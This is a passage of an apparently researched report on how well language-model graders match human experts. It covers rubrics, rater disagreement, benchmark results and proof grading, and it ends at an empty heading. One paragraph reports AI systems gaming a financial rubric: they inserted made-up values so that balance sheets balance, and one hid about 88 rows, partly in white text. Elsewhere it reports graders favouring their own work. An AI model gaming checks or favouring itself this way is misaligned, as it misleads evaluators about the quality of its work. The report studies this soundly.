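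The simplest option is to drop items on which graders disagree. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a study of model graders in Korean, two people scored each reply from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and the researchers excluded the roughly 17% of replies on which the scores differed by two points or more. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare model graders on clear items. But the remaining items are easier than the original set, so a grader's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would grade borderline replies. Dropping every split item from HealthBench would remove a larger share of the items about emergency referrals, which are among the most important, than of most others. It would also leave some contested items in the benchmark as if their grades were settled, because two physicians chosen at random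 will agree 52% of the time on replies that 60% of physicians would pass.

### More items or more raters per item?

With a fixed budget, every extra grade for one item means one fewer for another. If the evaluator only wants an average, such as a chatbot's pass rate, theory favours more items. With *N* items and *K* graders per item, the variance of the average is

*V*(items) / *N* + *V*(within) / (*NK*),

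where *V*(items) is the variance between items and *V*(within) is the variance between grades of the same item. The budget fixes *NK*, so only the first term can shrink, and it shrinks as *N* grows. For HealthBench, the earlier estimates give 0.071 for *V*(items) and 0.110 for *V*(within). With 1,000 grades to spend, one physician on each of 1,000 items would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and five physicians on each of 200 items would give 2.2. This assumes that the items are independent and that each physician's leniency doesn't affect many of them at once.

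An evaluator who wants to know how expert opinion divides on each item needs more than one grade per item, because a single grade can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. If 70% of physicians would pass a reply, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five graders and 6.5 with fifty.

Google researchers used simulations to study how to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a simulator that uses real human ratings to create two imaginary systems, one that gives the same range of answers as people and one that is slightly off. The researchers varied the budget and the number of raters per item, and checked how reliably an evaluation showed that the first system was better. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and more than ten were often necessary.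 More items helped most when the evaluation compared systems with the majority vote, and more raters helped most when it compared them with the full range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the split between items and raters suited the measure. The full study is *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues.

These results come mainly from lay people's ratings of subjective qualities, such as whether a comment is toxic or offensive, so they may not carry over to physicians. They were also calculated as if each item's ratings were independent of the others, although in practice one person rates many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), took this into account and found that evaluations need more ratings. On one set of social media comments, where the same people had rated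 whole batches, the budget needed for comparisons with the majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The best number of raters per item for such comparisons also varied widely, from 1 for these comments to 40 or 100 for two other datasets, so the advice to prefer more items for a majority vote is only a rough guide.

Other studies also reach different answers about how many ratings each item needs, depending on the purpose. In machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, found that three ratings per item led to the same decision as ten in 49 of 55 comparisons. In the other six, the model failed with three ratings but narrowly passed with ten.

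An evaluator can rarely afford to have ten physicians grade every reply. To compare chatbots' average scores, she could have one physician grade most of the replies and several grade a random sample. The sample would show how often a second opinion would have changed the grade.

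## When does a model grader match experts if experts have written the rubric or the answer?

An expert can influence a grade without reading the reply by writing a rubric or a reference answer. The grader who compares the reply with it has to read carefully but may not need to know the subject. Language models read quickly and cheaply, so in many recent benchmarks experts write the rubric or answer and a model does the grading. How closely the models' grades match the experts' varies a great deal between benchmarks, largely because some rubrics and answers leave much more to the grader's judgement than others.

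### Putting the expert's knowledge into the criterion

Here is how it could work for the maximum dose in the reply to the patient with back pain:

1. A pharmacist looks up the limit in the product information. Suppose it is 4,000 mg in 24 hours.
2. She writes the criterion "The reply says that an adult may take at most 4,000 mg in 24 hours".
3. She lists the equivalents that the grader should accept, such as eight 500 mg tablets a day.
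4. The grader finds the figure in the reply, converts it if necessary, and compares it with the criterion.

A reply that allows two 500 mg tablets every four hours allows six doses a day, or 6,000 mg, so the grader marks the criterion as not met. Step 4 takes arithmetic but no knowledge of pharmacology. If the pharmacist had written only "The reply gives the correct maximum dose", the grader would have had to supply the figure, and a model might have supplied an outdated one.

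*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for writing criteria like these. The benchmark has 1,100 questions about law and finance, for which 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria. Each criterion must be correct, cover a single point, be either true or false of a reply, and contain all the information needed to score it. Together, the criteria for a question should cover everything in a perfect reply without penalising the same mistake twice. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a reply shouldn't do, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

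These rules are easier to follow for some items than for others. "The reply tells the patient to go to hospital today" is simple to check, but "The warning is urgent enough" is not, because the clinician hasn't said how urgent is enough. She could replace it with "The warning comes before any other advice", but then a weak warning would pass if it came first, and a strong one would fail if it came second.

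### Grading with and without the expert's notes

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had a model grade the same work with and without a rubric. Each of the 25 tasks was to build a complete financial spreadsheet, such as one that works out whether a company could repay the debt from a buyout. Professionals did ten of the tasks, which took them 18 hours each on average. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools for reading spreadsheets and looking up companies' official filings.

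The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human grades when it used a finance professional's rubric, and 0.20 when it had only a short guideline by someone without financial expertise. The rubric described what earned each number of points, and the grader went through it category by category. The guideline set a scale from 0 to 100 and mentioned accurate data, completeness, working formulas and tidy formatting.

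This is a large improvement, but the sample is small. People graded the work of two AI systems on ten tasks, so the correlations probably come from 20 spreadsheets. At that sample size, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.26 to 0.59 without the rubric and from 0.26 to 0.84 with it. The intervals overlap, but the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because the model graded the same spreadsheets both times. The rubric also split one judgement into many smaller ones, which might have helped even without any financial knowledge in it. Testing a detailed checklist written by a non-expert would have separated the effect of splitting the judgement from the effect of the expert's knowledge.

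Even with the rubric, the model did far worse than the human graders, whose scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a lead expert. Most of these graders were trained annotators with finance degrees and two to three years of work with financial data, who had built templates but not whole financial models from scratch. So a good rubric may let people with some training grade nearly as an expert would. However, a finance analyst guided the annotators and verified their scores, which may have raised the correlation.

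OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard grading is when graders are asked only which piece of work is better. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include drafting a legal document and designing a factory layout. Experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by humans and AI systems. They could consider style and layout as well as accuracy, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

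The OpenAI team also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting half credit when only one of the two graders called a tie. Chance agreement is 50%, and correcting for it widens the gap, to about 0.31 for the model and 0.42 for two experts. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the model a full substitute for experts.

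### Why the gap between models and people varies

The table compares how well models agreed with human graders and how well the human graders agreed with one another or, for FrontierFinance, with the lead expert:

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Model and humans | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| PRBench | Whether an answer meets an expert's criterion | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |
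| FrontierFinance | How many points a spreadsheet earns on an expert's rubric | correlation 0.63 | correlation 0.97 |
| MKA | Whether a piece of work meets an expert's criterion, which usually states the expected value | 96.2% (kappa 0.91) | 99.8% (kappa 0.996) |

The figures in the last row come from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark. Its 200 tasks require an AI system to read material such as blueprints, scans and maps, and to produce a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The professional who wrote each task also solved it and wrote its rubric, which has 71 criteria on average. The criteria are so explicit that the model grader, GPT-6 Luna, grades without the task's input files. For example, it doesn't need to measure a blueprint, because the criterion states the length and how far off an answer may be.

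To test this grader, three experts independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Unlike the model, they could see the input files. If the rubrics had left out something important, only the experts could have found it there, so their high agreement with the model suggests that the rubrics contained nearly everything the grader needed.

PRBench's criteria are also true or false, but its experts agreed much less. Two experts and three models graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.605 and 0.603, compared with 0.589), while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with them somewhat less (0.535). In a separate check, a second expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, so the experts seem to agree fairly well on what an answer should contain, but less well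 on whether a particular answer contains it. Some of the criteria concern how an answer handles uncertainty or how useful it is in practice, which are harder to check by comparing text than a length on a blueprint is.

PRBench's two figures for agreement between experts are slightly inconsistent, unless Akyürek and colleagues averaged the two measures differently. The experts had a macro-F1 of 0.813 and a kappa of 0.59. With two labels, kappa can't be lower than twice the macro-F1 minus 1, so theirs should be at least 0.63. (The two doctors in the skewed set had a macro-F1 of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.44.) The best models agree with experts slightly more or slightly less than the experts agree with each other, depending on which figure is right.

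When a model agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, this may be because the experts are inconsistent. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians about as well as they matched each other, but the physicians often disagreed. On MKA, the model disagrees with an expert on 3.8% of criteria, far less often than on GDPval. But two experts on MKA disagree on only 0.2%, so the model disagrees 19 times as often as they do. On GDPval, the model disagrees with experts only about 1.2 times as often as they disagree with each other.

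A model that agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does can still improve. PRBench's two experts have a kappa of 0.59 with each other. If their errors are independent and they use the two labels about equally often, a grader that was always right would have a kappa of about √0.59, or 0.77, with either of them. The best models reach 0.60, which is close to the second expert's agreement but well below a perfect grader's.

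MKA's figure for agreement between experts may be unusually high. Its three experts were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. If their errors were independent, each expert made only about one error per thousand criteria, which is very few for people checking long documents by hand. The study also left out the less important criteria and some of the easy passes. Other experts or a different selection of criteria might produce more disagreement.

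Graders also need to be able to inspect the work. Singh and colleagues let theirs view the pages as images and run code on the files, because extracted text omits charts and page images don't show spreadsheet formulas. GDPval's grader had no internet access and could run only one programming language, and the team excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. Access to the files isn't always enough, since the FrontierFinance grader could read the spreadsheets and still did much worse than people. When the human graders there disagreed with the expert, it was usually about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and seldom about a number. Whether a spreadsheet can be checked and maintained is hard to judge by comparing it with a written value.

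These benchmarks also used older and newer models as graders, so some of the variation may come from the models rather than the rubrics. Having one model grade with several versions of the same rubric, from vague to explicit, would be a better test of how much the wording matters.

### The errors that remain

Model graders with a rubric tend to be lenient. On MKA, the model passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts had passed. Many of the wrong passes were for responses that contained the right value somewhere but gave a different one as the final answer. The wrong fails were often for responses that made the same point as the rubric in different words.

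The dose item could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the reply gives the limit as 4,000 mg but then tells the patient to take two 500 mg tablets every four hours. A grader that checks only for the right figure will pass it, even though a patient following the instructions could take 6,000 mg. The pharmacist can prevent this by adding "and gives no instructions that would exceed this amount" to the criterion, but she has to anticipate the problem or notice it in a trial run.

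How much leniency matters depends on the purpose. With MKA's error rates, a system that truly meets a share *p* of the criteria would get a measured score of

0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*) = 0.071 + 0.908*p*.

A true score of 50% would become 52.5%, and a true score of 90% would become 88.8%. The averages are therefore close to correct, as long as the grader is equally lenient with every system. But the grader misses about one failure in fourteen, which is a bigger concern for an evaluator who wants to catch serious mistakes.

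Leniency was a bigger problem in FrontierFinance. The grader gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 average scores of 87.5% and 83.0% over all 25 tasks. People graded only ten of the tasks, and gave averages of 70.9% and 61.8%. The gaps of 17 and 21 points are inexact because the sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also report that the grader consistently scored the AI systems' work too high. The correlation of 0.63 doesn't reflect this, because adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change a correlation.

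A model may also be more lenient with some systems than with others. Krumdick and colleagues found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured its own work, and excluded its results from one of their analyses. GDPval's grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI model as their grader so that it wouldn't favour Google's own systems. A rubric leaves less room for favouritism, but a grader that still has discretion can show it.

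### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

A grader that only checks criteria can overlook an error that the expert who wrote them didn't foresee. A reply could state the right dose, tell the patient to go to hospital and then recommend a dangerous combination of medicines. If no criterion covers combinations, the reply gets full marks. A clinician would see the problem at once, even if the question on her grading form was about something else.

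Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* that the grader for their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, checks whether an answer satisfies each criterion but doesn't look for false or unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer. PRBench's negative criteria help catch mistakes that its experts expected. An evaluator could also add a general criterion such as "The reply contains no dangerous advice", but the grader would then need the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to provide.

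The risk is greater when the system knows the rubric. FrontierFinance gave the rubric, with the task, to both the AI systems and the professionals who did the same work. The rubric rewarded balance sheets that balance, and the systems often made theirs balance by inserting implausible, made-up values. One system used about 88 hidden rows, partly in white text, to reproduce the effect of a standard spreadsheet function. A grader that checks only whether the totals match or the results table is present may give credit for both. Rubric writers therefore have to consider how someone could meet a criterion without doing what it is meant to measure.

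### Who writes the rubric or the answer

An evaluator who lacks experts could have a model write the reference answers too, but if that model gets a drug's maximum dose wrong, a grader that applies its answer will fail correct replies. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested how much the source of the reference matters, using chatbots' answers that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. Some of the questions were about finance, such as how different accounting methods report one company's stake in another. A small model with good human-written references agreed with the labels better than a much stronger model with model-written references. Improving the references can therefore help more than using a stronger grader when the task is to check facts.

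BusinessCaseBench uses checklists that a model wrote from experts' solutions. Its 615 questions come from case studies that business schools use for teaching, and each case has an official solution for instructors. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers with both the checklist and the solution.

To check this process, three people who had graded in business schools wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before seeing the automated versions. On ten answers that all three graded, the automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores. With only ten answers, the true correlation could be close to zero or close to 0.9. A low correlation would also be hard to interpret, because the graders disagreed about which criteria to use and whether the answers met them.

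After seeing the automated rubrics, the graders rated all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the blind comparison, because accepting a reasonable list is easier than noticing what it omits. A better check would be to count how many important points from the graders' own rubrics are missing from the automated ones.

Patel and colleagues also had three small models from different companies grade the same answers. All three ranked the tested chatbots in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions, even when given the same expert solution and checklist.

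Experts' rubrics contain mistakes too. In PRBench, a second expert rejected about 6% of the criteria. A typical question has 16 or 17 criteria, so on average about one per question is disputable. Agreement between graders won't reveal these mistakes, so a second expert needs to review the rubric, ideally along with some answers that the first expert hasn't seen.

Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time, but it can take less than grading by hand. Each MKA task took an expert three to eight hours, including assembling the files and solving it, or 600 to 1,600 hours for 200 tasks, not counting the reviewers' time. To assess one AI system, GDPval's experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons at over an hour each. Comparing a new system would take about as long again, whereas MKA's rubrics can be used to grade any number of systems.

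The saving lasts only as long as good systems still score differently on the rubric. Four earlier models already reliably passed 6,396 of MKA's 14,284 criteria, and Singh and colleagues report results on the rest separately. As systems improve, experts will have to write harder criteria. These may also be less explicit, because systems often first learn to produce the qualities that are easiest to put into words.

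### Does equal agreement put models on a par with experts?

If a model agrees with two experts as well as they agree with each other, nobody could tell from the agreement figures alone which of the three is the model. The figures also give no reason to favor the experts' labels over the model's, since agreement doesn't show who is right.

But it doesn't follow that the model is as accurate as the experts. Suppose two experts and a model each grade 100 criteria. All three give the same verdict on 70, and those verdicts are right. On the other 30, one grader disagrees with the other two, and each of the three is the odd one out ten times. Every pair then agrees on exactly 80 criteria. How accurate they are depends on who is right about the 30:

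| On the 30 contested criteria | Each expert's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is always right | 90% | 90% |
| The model is always right | 80% | 100% |
| The model is always wrong | 90% | 70% |

The agreement figures are identical in all three cases. To find out which case applies, someone has to check the contested criteria against something other than another opinion, starting with the ten on which the model disagrees with both experts. Singh and colleagues did some of this when they examined the model's errors on MKA. The model had sometimes given an interactive page a failing grade after reading its code without running it. The experts' grades are more trustworthy there because they tried the page and it worked.

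On other items, it is less clear that the experts' grades should take priority. An expert who wrote a criterion knows what she meant by it, which gives her an advantage over other graders. But if she and her colleagues also provide the human grades, their agreement may partly reflect shared understandings that they never wrote down. For example, the three experts in the study of empathic messages were also its co-authors. A model that disagrees with them may have misread the criterion, or it may have applied it as written. If an outside expert who has only the written instructions agrees with the model, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone counts the model's grade as an error.

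## Where do model graders fail when they must supply the expertise themselves?

If a criterion doesn't state the maximum dose of a painkiller, a model grader has to supply that figure itself, and its grades will be only as reliable as the figure. Mathematical proofs are a good test of graders that must supply their own expertise, because one false step can invalidate a proof, however well the rest reads, and a mathematician who finds the step can usually show others exactly what is wrong with it.

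A model can reach the correct final answer with an invalid proof, so graders need to check the proof too. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly for problems from school mathematics competitions. On problems with a final answer, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its score when judges also required a valid proof. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect attempts included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

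### Passing proofs that experts fail

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as graders of university-level proofs. The proofs were attempts by five AI systems at 272 problems in ten areas of mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training scored the attempts from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass, which allowed for small faults of presentation. The model graders had a rubric that the experts had refined to match their own standards. But a rubric can't list every way a proof might go wrong, so the graders still had to follow the argument.

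The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Here are the results for three of the graders, where "bad" proofs are those the experts failed and "good" proofs are those they passed:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Bad proofs among its passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 18% |
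| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the others by arithmetic.)

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best of the seven graders at rejecting bad proofs, but it still passed more than a third of them. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%, for a total error rate of 21%, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2 Pro. So matching the experts' pass rate is weak evidence that a grader is accurate.

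One of the AI system's proofs, for example, assumed that a graph (a network of points and links) was finite, although the problem also allowed infinite graphs. The proof worked through the graph step by step and needed the steps to end. Each step may look fine, and the conclusion is the one the problem asks for, so a grader has to notice that the proof relies on an assumption the problem doesn't state.

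Some wrong passes were less serious than that. The experts gave 0.75 to many proofs that were sound in outline but had a subtle gap, and a grader that gave such a proof 0.9 would be counted as passing a bad proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.13 on average. That may be close enough for a student's homework, but a mathematician who wants to rely on the theorem needs to know about a gap in its proof.

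Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that a model's own standard of rigour largely overrides its instructions. They may be right, but this is a poor test because the experts had graded with the original rubric. A model that followed the stricter one perfectly would also have agreed with them less.

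All seven graders are behind current models, so these rates don't show how often the best graders now make the same mistakes.

### Polished proofs with a false step

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. When six models marked the same proofs with only the problem and the proof in front of them, all six gave higher marks than the experts on average, by 0.9 points for o3, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 2.6 for GPT-4o.

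Ma and colleagues compared o3's marks in this condition with its marks when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which together removed almost all of its average bias. Without them, it gave weak proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points more and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less. A grader that can't tell how far a proof has got, and so stays near the middle of the scale, would mark this way. Because most of the proofs were weak, o3's marks were too high on average.

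Part of this gap may come from differences in partial credit rather than missed errors. The experts used the same marking schemes, which set the points for each partial result, and a grader without the scheme has to guess. It might reasonably give 2 points or 4 to a proof that gets halfway. But differences in partial credit can't explain the largest gaps. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the reference material differed most, by at least 4 points, and found that 80% looked sophisticated but had a fundamental logical error. o3 gave one such proof 7 without the reference material, calling it essentially correct, but gave it 1 with the material, after finding that a key inequality fails for some values.

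Freitag and colleagues argued that translations by weaker AI systems are easier to grade. For proofs, this was true of o3 only when it had the reference material. Ma and colleagues had experts mark proofs by two small models, and about 70% of the proofs deserved no points. With the reference material, o3's average error on the small models' proofs was 0.49 points, about half its error on the stronger systems' proofs (0.96). Without it, the error was 1.76 points, slightly more than the 1.68 on the stronger systems' proofs, so o3 gave substantial credit even to proofs that deserved none.

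### Reliable rankings, unreliable grades

*IMO-Bench*, a set of tests by Google DeepMind at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, shows that a high correlation between model and expert grades can be misleading. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They used it to grade proofs by 14 AI systems and compared each system's average grade with the average human experts gave it. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

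These figures compare averages, which hide random errors in single grades, and the systems differed widely in ability. On the advanced problems, the experts' average grades ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, with only two systems above 25%. Any sensible grader would rank those two highest. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation fell to 0.87.

In a separate test of single grades, Luong and colleagues gave five models 1,000 proofs, without reference solutions or guidelines, and asked them to classify each as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four categories were about equally common, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right on 54.0% of the proofs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the grader with the high correlations, was right on 44.3%.

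The two tests differ in both averaging and reference material, so we can't tell how much each matters. Even with the reference material, the grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend that people check individual grades, and they used human grades for all their main results.

Their results also show that being good at writing proofs doesn't make a model good at grading them. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad earned 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems, while o3 earned 20.5%. As a grader, Deep Think chose the right category for 50.2% of proofs, slightly fewer than o3, but its marks differed from the human marks by an average of 18.4% of the scale, compared with 20.2% for o3.

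### Evidence that a model can match human judges

Model graders look much better in the Open Proof Corpus. Its human judges had taken part in the Olympiad or come close to selection for it, and they marked each proof only as correct or incorrect. Without seeing a reference solution, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time on 292 of the proofs. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

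If people make their mistakes independently, agreement of 90.4% means that each person is right about 95% of the time, as Dekoninck and colleagues point out. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would be right on about 94% of the proofs. But most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one judge misses is probably hard for the others to see, including the model. If so, both accuracy figures are too high.

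GPT-5 did far worse in the study by Ma and colleagues, where its marks without reference material were within one point of the experts' for only 46.5% of the proofs. But there it had to decide how much an incomplete proof was worth, while here it only had to decide whether a proof was completely right. This also helps explain why a reference solution, which helped so much with marks out of 7, made hardly any difference to GPT-5's verdicts here (89.0% with it, 89.3% without).

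The simpler question doesn't explain everything, because Gonzalez and colleagues found the same leniency when they asked their graders only for a pass or a fail. The figures above imply that GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of their proofs, less often than the older GPT-5 did on the Open Proof Corpus. The most likely reason is that the problems Gonzalez and colleagues used come from university courses and graduate exams, whereas about 84% of those in the corpus are high-school level. Differences in what counts as a pass may also have contributed.

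The choice of model makes a large difference too. GPT-4.1, released four months before GPT-5, gave the right verdict on 61.4% of the same 292 proofs. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a grader that failed every proof would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 is also the grader in HealthBench, where it uses physicians' criteria that specify what to look for. A model's performance with such criteria is evidently a poor guide to its performance without them, and a bad result for one model is weak evidence about its successors.

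### Model graders that are too strict

Model graders are sometimes too strict as well. In complex analysis, an area of calculus, Grok 4's scores were on average 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 below. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick's were 0.36 above. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the strictness to the models marking down standard calculations with some steps left out, which experts in the field accept. The quality of the proofs may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Most of the proofs in complex analysis were good, so grading mistakes could hardly raise their scores, while many of those in combinatorics were bad, so mistakes could raise their scores a lot.

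*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives clearer evidence of excessive strictness. The study used 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course on economics and computing. The parts built on one another. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, each chose a rubric item for every part. The model had the instructor's solution as well as the rubric. It ran twice, and a third run picked the better result.

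When grading the quality of the solution, the two assistants chose the same rubric item 86.7% of the time. The model matched the graduate assistant 67.3% of the time and the undergraduate 62.7%. All three nearly always agreed on the first part of the question, but on the last part the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and with the model only 33.3%.

The model often found real mistakes but treated them as major when the assistants considered them minor. It also took off marks for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's. Disagreements between the assistants mostly arose when one of them had missed an error. So the model lacked knowledge of what this course expected, which wasn't in the rubric or the reference solution, more than it lacked mathematics. The growing gap in the later parts probably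 has a similar cause. Human graders who have already taken off marks for a mistake often forgive its consequences further on.

This was one question in one course, and some of the gap may be due to the small model. But stronger graders have made similar mistakes. The best grader in the study by Ma and colleagues combined five runs of o3 and had the reference material. It marked proofs more than a point too low about as often as too high (12.2% and 10.8% of proofs). It sometimes penalized one flaw twice, or marked a proof down for a false start that the writer had abandoned for a correct argument.

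Knowing that a model grader is "strict" or "lenient" isn't enough to correct its scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The same grader may score a confident false proof too high and a correct proof that leaves out routine steps too low, and a fixed adjustment would make one of those errors worse.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest having the model flag possible problems for a person to review, instead of choosing the final grade itself. That would use the errors the model finds and let someone who knows the course judge how serious they are.

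### What a formal proof checker settles

Mathematical proofs can be checked without an expert or a model as the grader. Someone can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Confident prose doesn't affect the result, and the program rejects a proof if a step is missing.

But the program checks only the statement it receives, so somebody has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem. Suppose that whoever translates the problem about arbitrary graphs into Lean writes "finite graph" by mistake. The checker will then accept the flawed argument, which it would reject under a faithful translation, because the argument is a valid proof of the weaker theorem. A translation might also include two assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows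 from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem.

An expert still has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the original problem, but she doesn't have to read the proof, which may run to many pages. The comparison takes knowledge of both the mathematics and the formal language, because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else.

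A formal checker is also a poor substitute for many of the grades discussed above. It gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap gets the same result as nonsense. It doesn't measure whether a reader would find the proof clear. It also can't grade a proof in ordinary language until someone has translated it into formal language, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation as brittle.

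In 2025, AI systems were also much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best publicly available formal prover solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample of 114. A private multi-stage system had reached 50% with formal proofs. These figures will soon be out of date, and they show how hard it is to produce a formal proof, not how far to trust one that passes.

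### Advice on diet and mental health

Most professional judgements have no equivalent of a formal checker. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, studied two fields in which a grader has to combine facts with clinical judgement. They wrote 25 requests for advice about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair, and so did GPT-4. This table shows how often they agreed about which answer was better overall:

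| Pair | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Experts and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

A coin toss would have matched the experts half the time, so GPT-4 did little better than chance. But the evidence is weak because the samples seem small. GPT-4's percentages are consistent with 25 comparisons in each field. If so, telling it to act as an expert produced one more match per field. The results for individual topics, such as accuracy and clarity, seem to rest on about ten comparisons each. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

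GPT-4's explanations often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice of the kind that experts objected to, and praised the answer for following the request. One dietitian, for example, rejected an answer because it didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. A psychologist objected to an answer that told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms.

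The dietitian's objection is based mainly on a fact, which an evaluator could put in a reference answer. The psychologist's is based on a professional standard, that nobody should diagnose a stranger from two symptoms. An answer could break this rule and still name the right condition, so checking it against the facts wouldn't reveal the problem. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred a short answer that wouldn't overwhelm an anxious client.

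Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain each choice only after it had made it, so its explanations may be plausible justifications that had little to do with the verdict. But a grader that can't name the danger in an answer, even when asked to explain its choice, probably didn't take that danger into account.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had picked up lay people's preferences, because developers mostly use lay raters to train models on human feedback. They had ten crowd workers in each field compare the same answers. The crowd workers agreed significantly more with GPT-4 under its ordinary instructions than when it was told to act as an expert. This fits their suspicion, though it doesn't show that training was the cause. Agreement with lay raters is weak evidence that a grader recognises dangerous advice.

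GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages describe an older generation of model graders. The distinction between a missing fact and a missing standard still applies. A newer model may well recognise the signs of an overdose but could prefer a long, thorough reply to one that tells the patient in its first sentence to go to hospital, unless the evaluator has said whether thoroughness or urgency matters more.

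### Written judgments in a Polish legal exam

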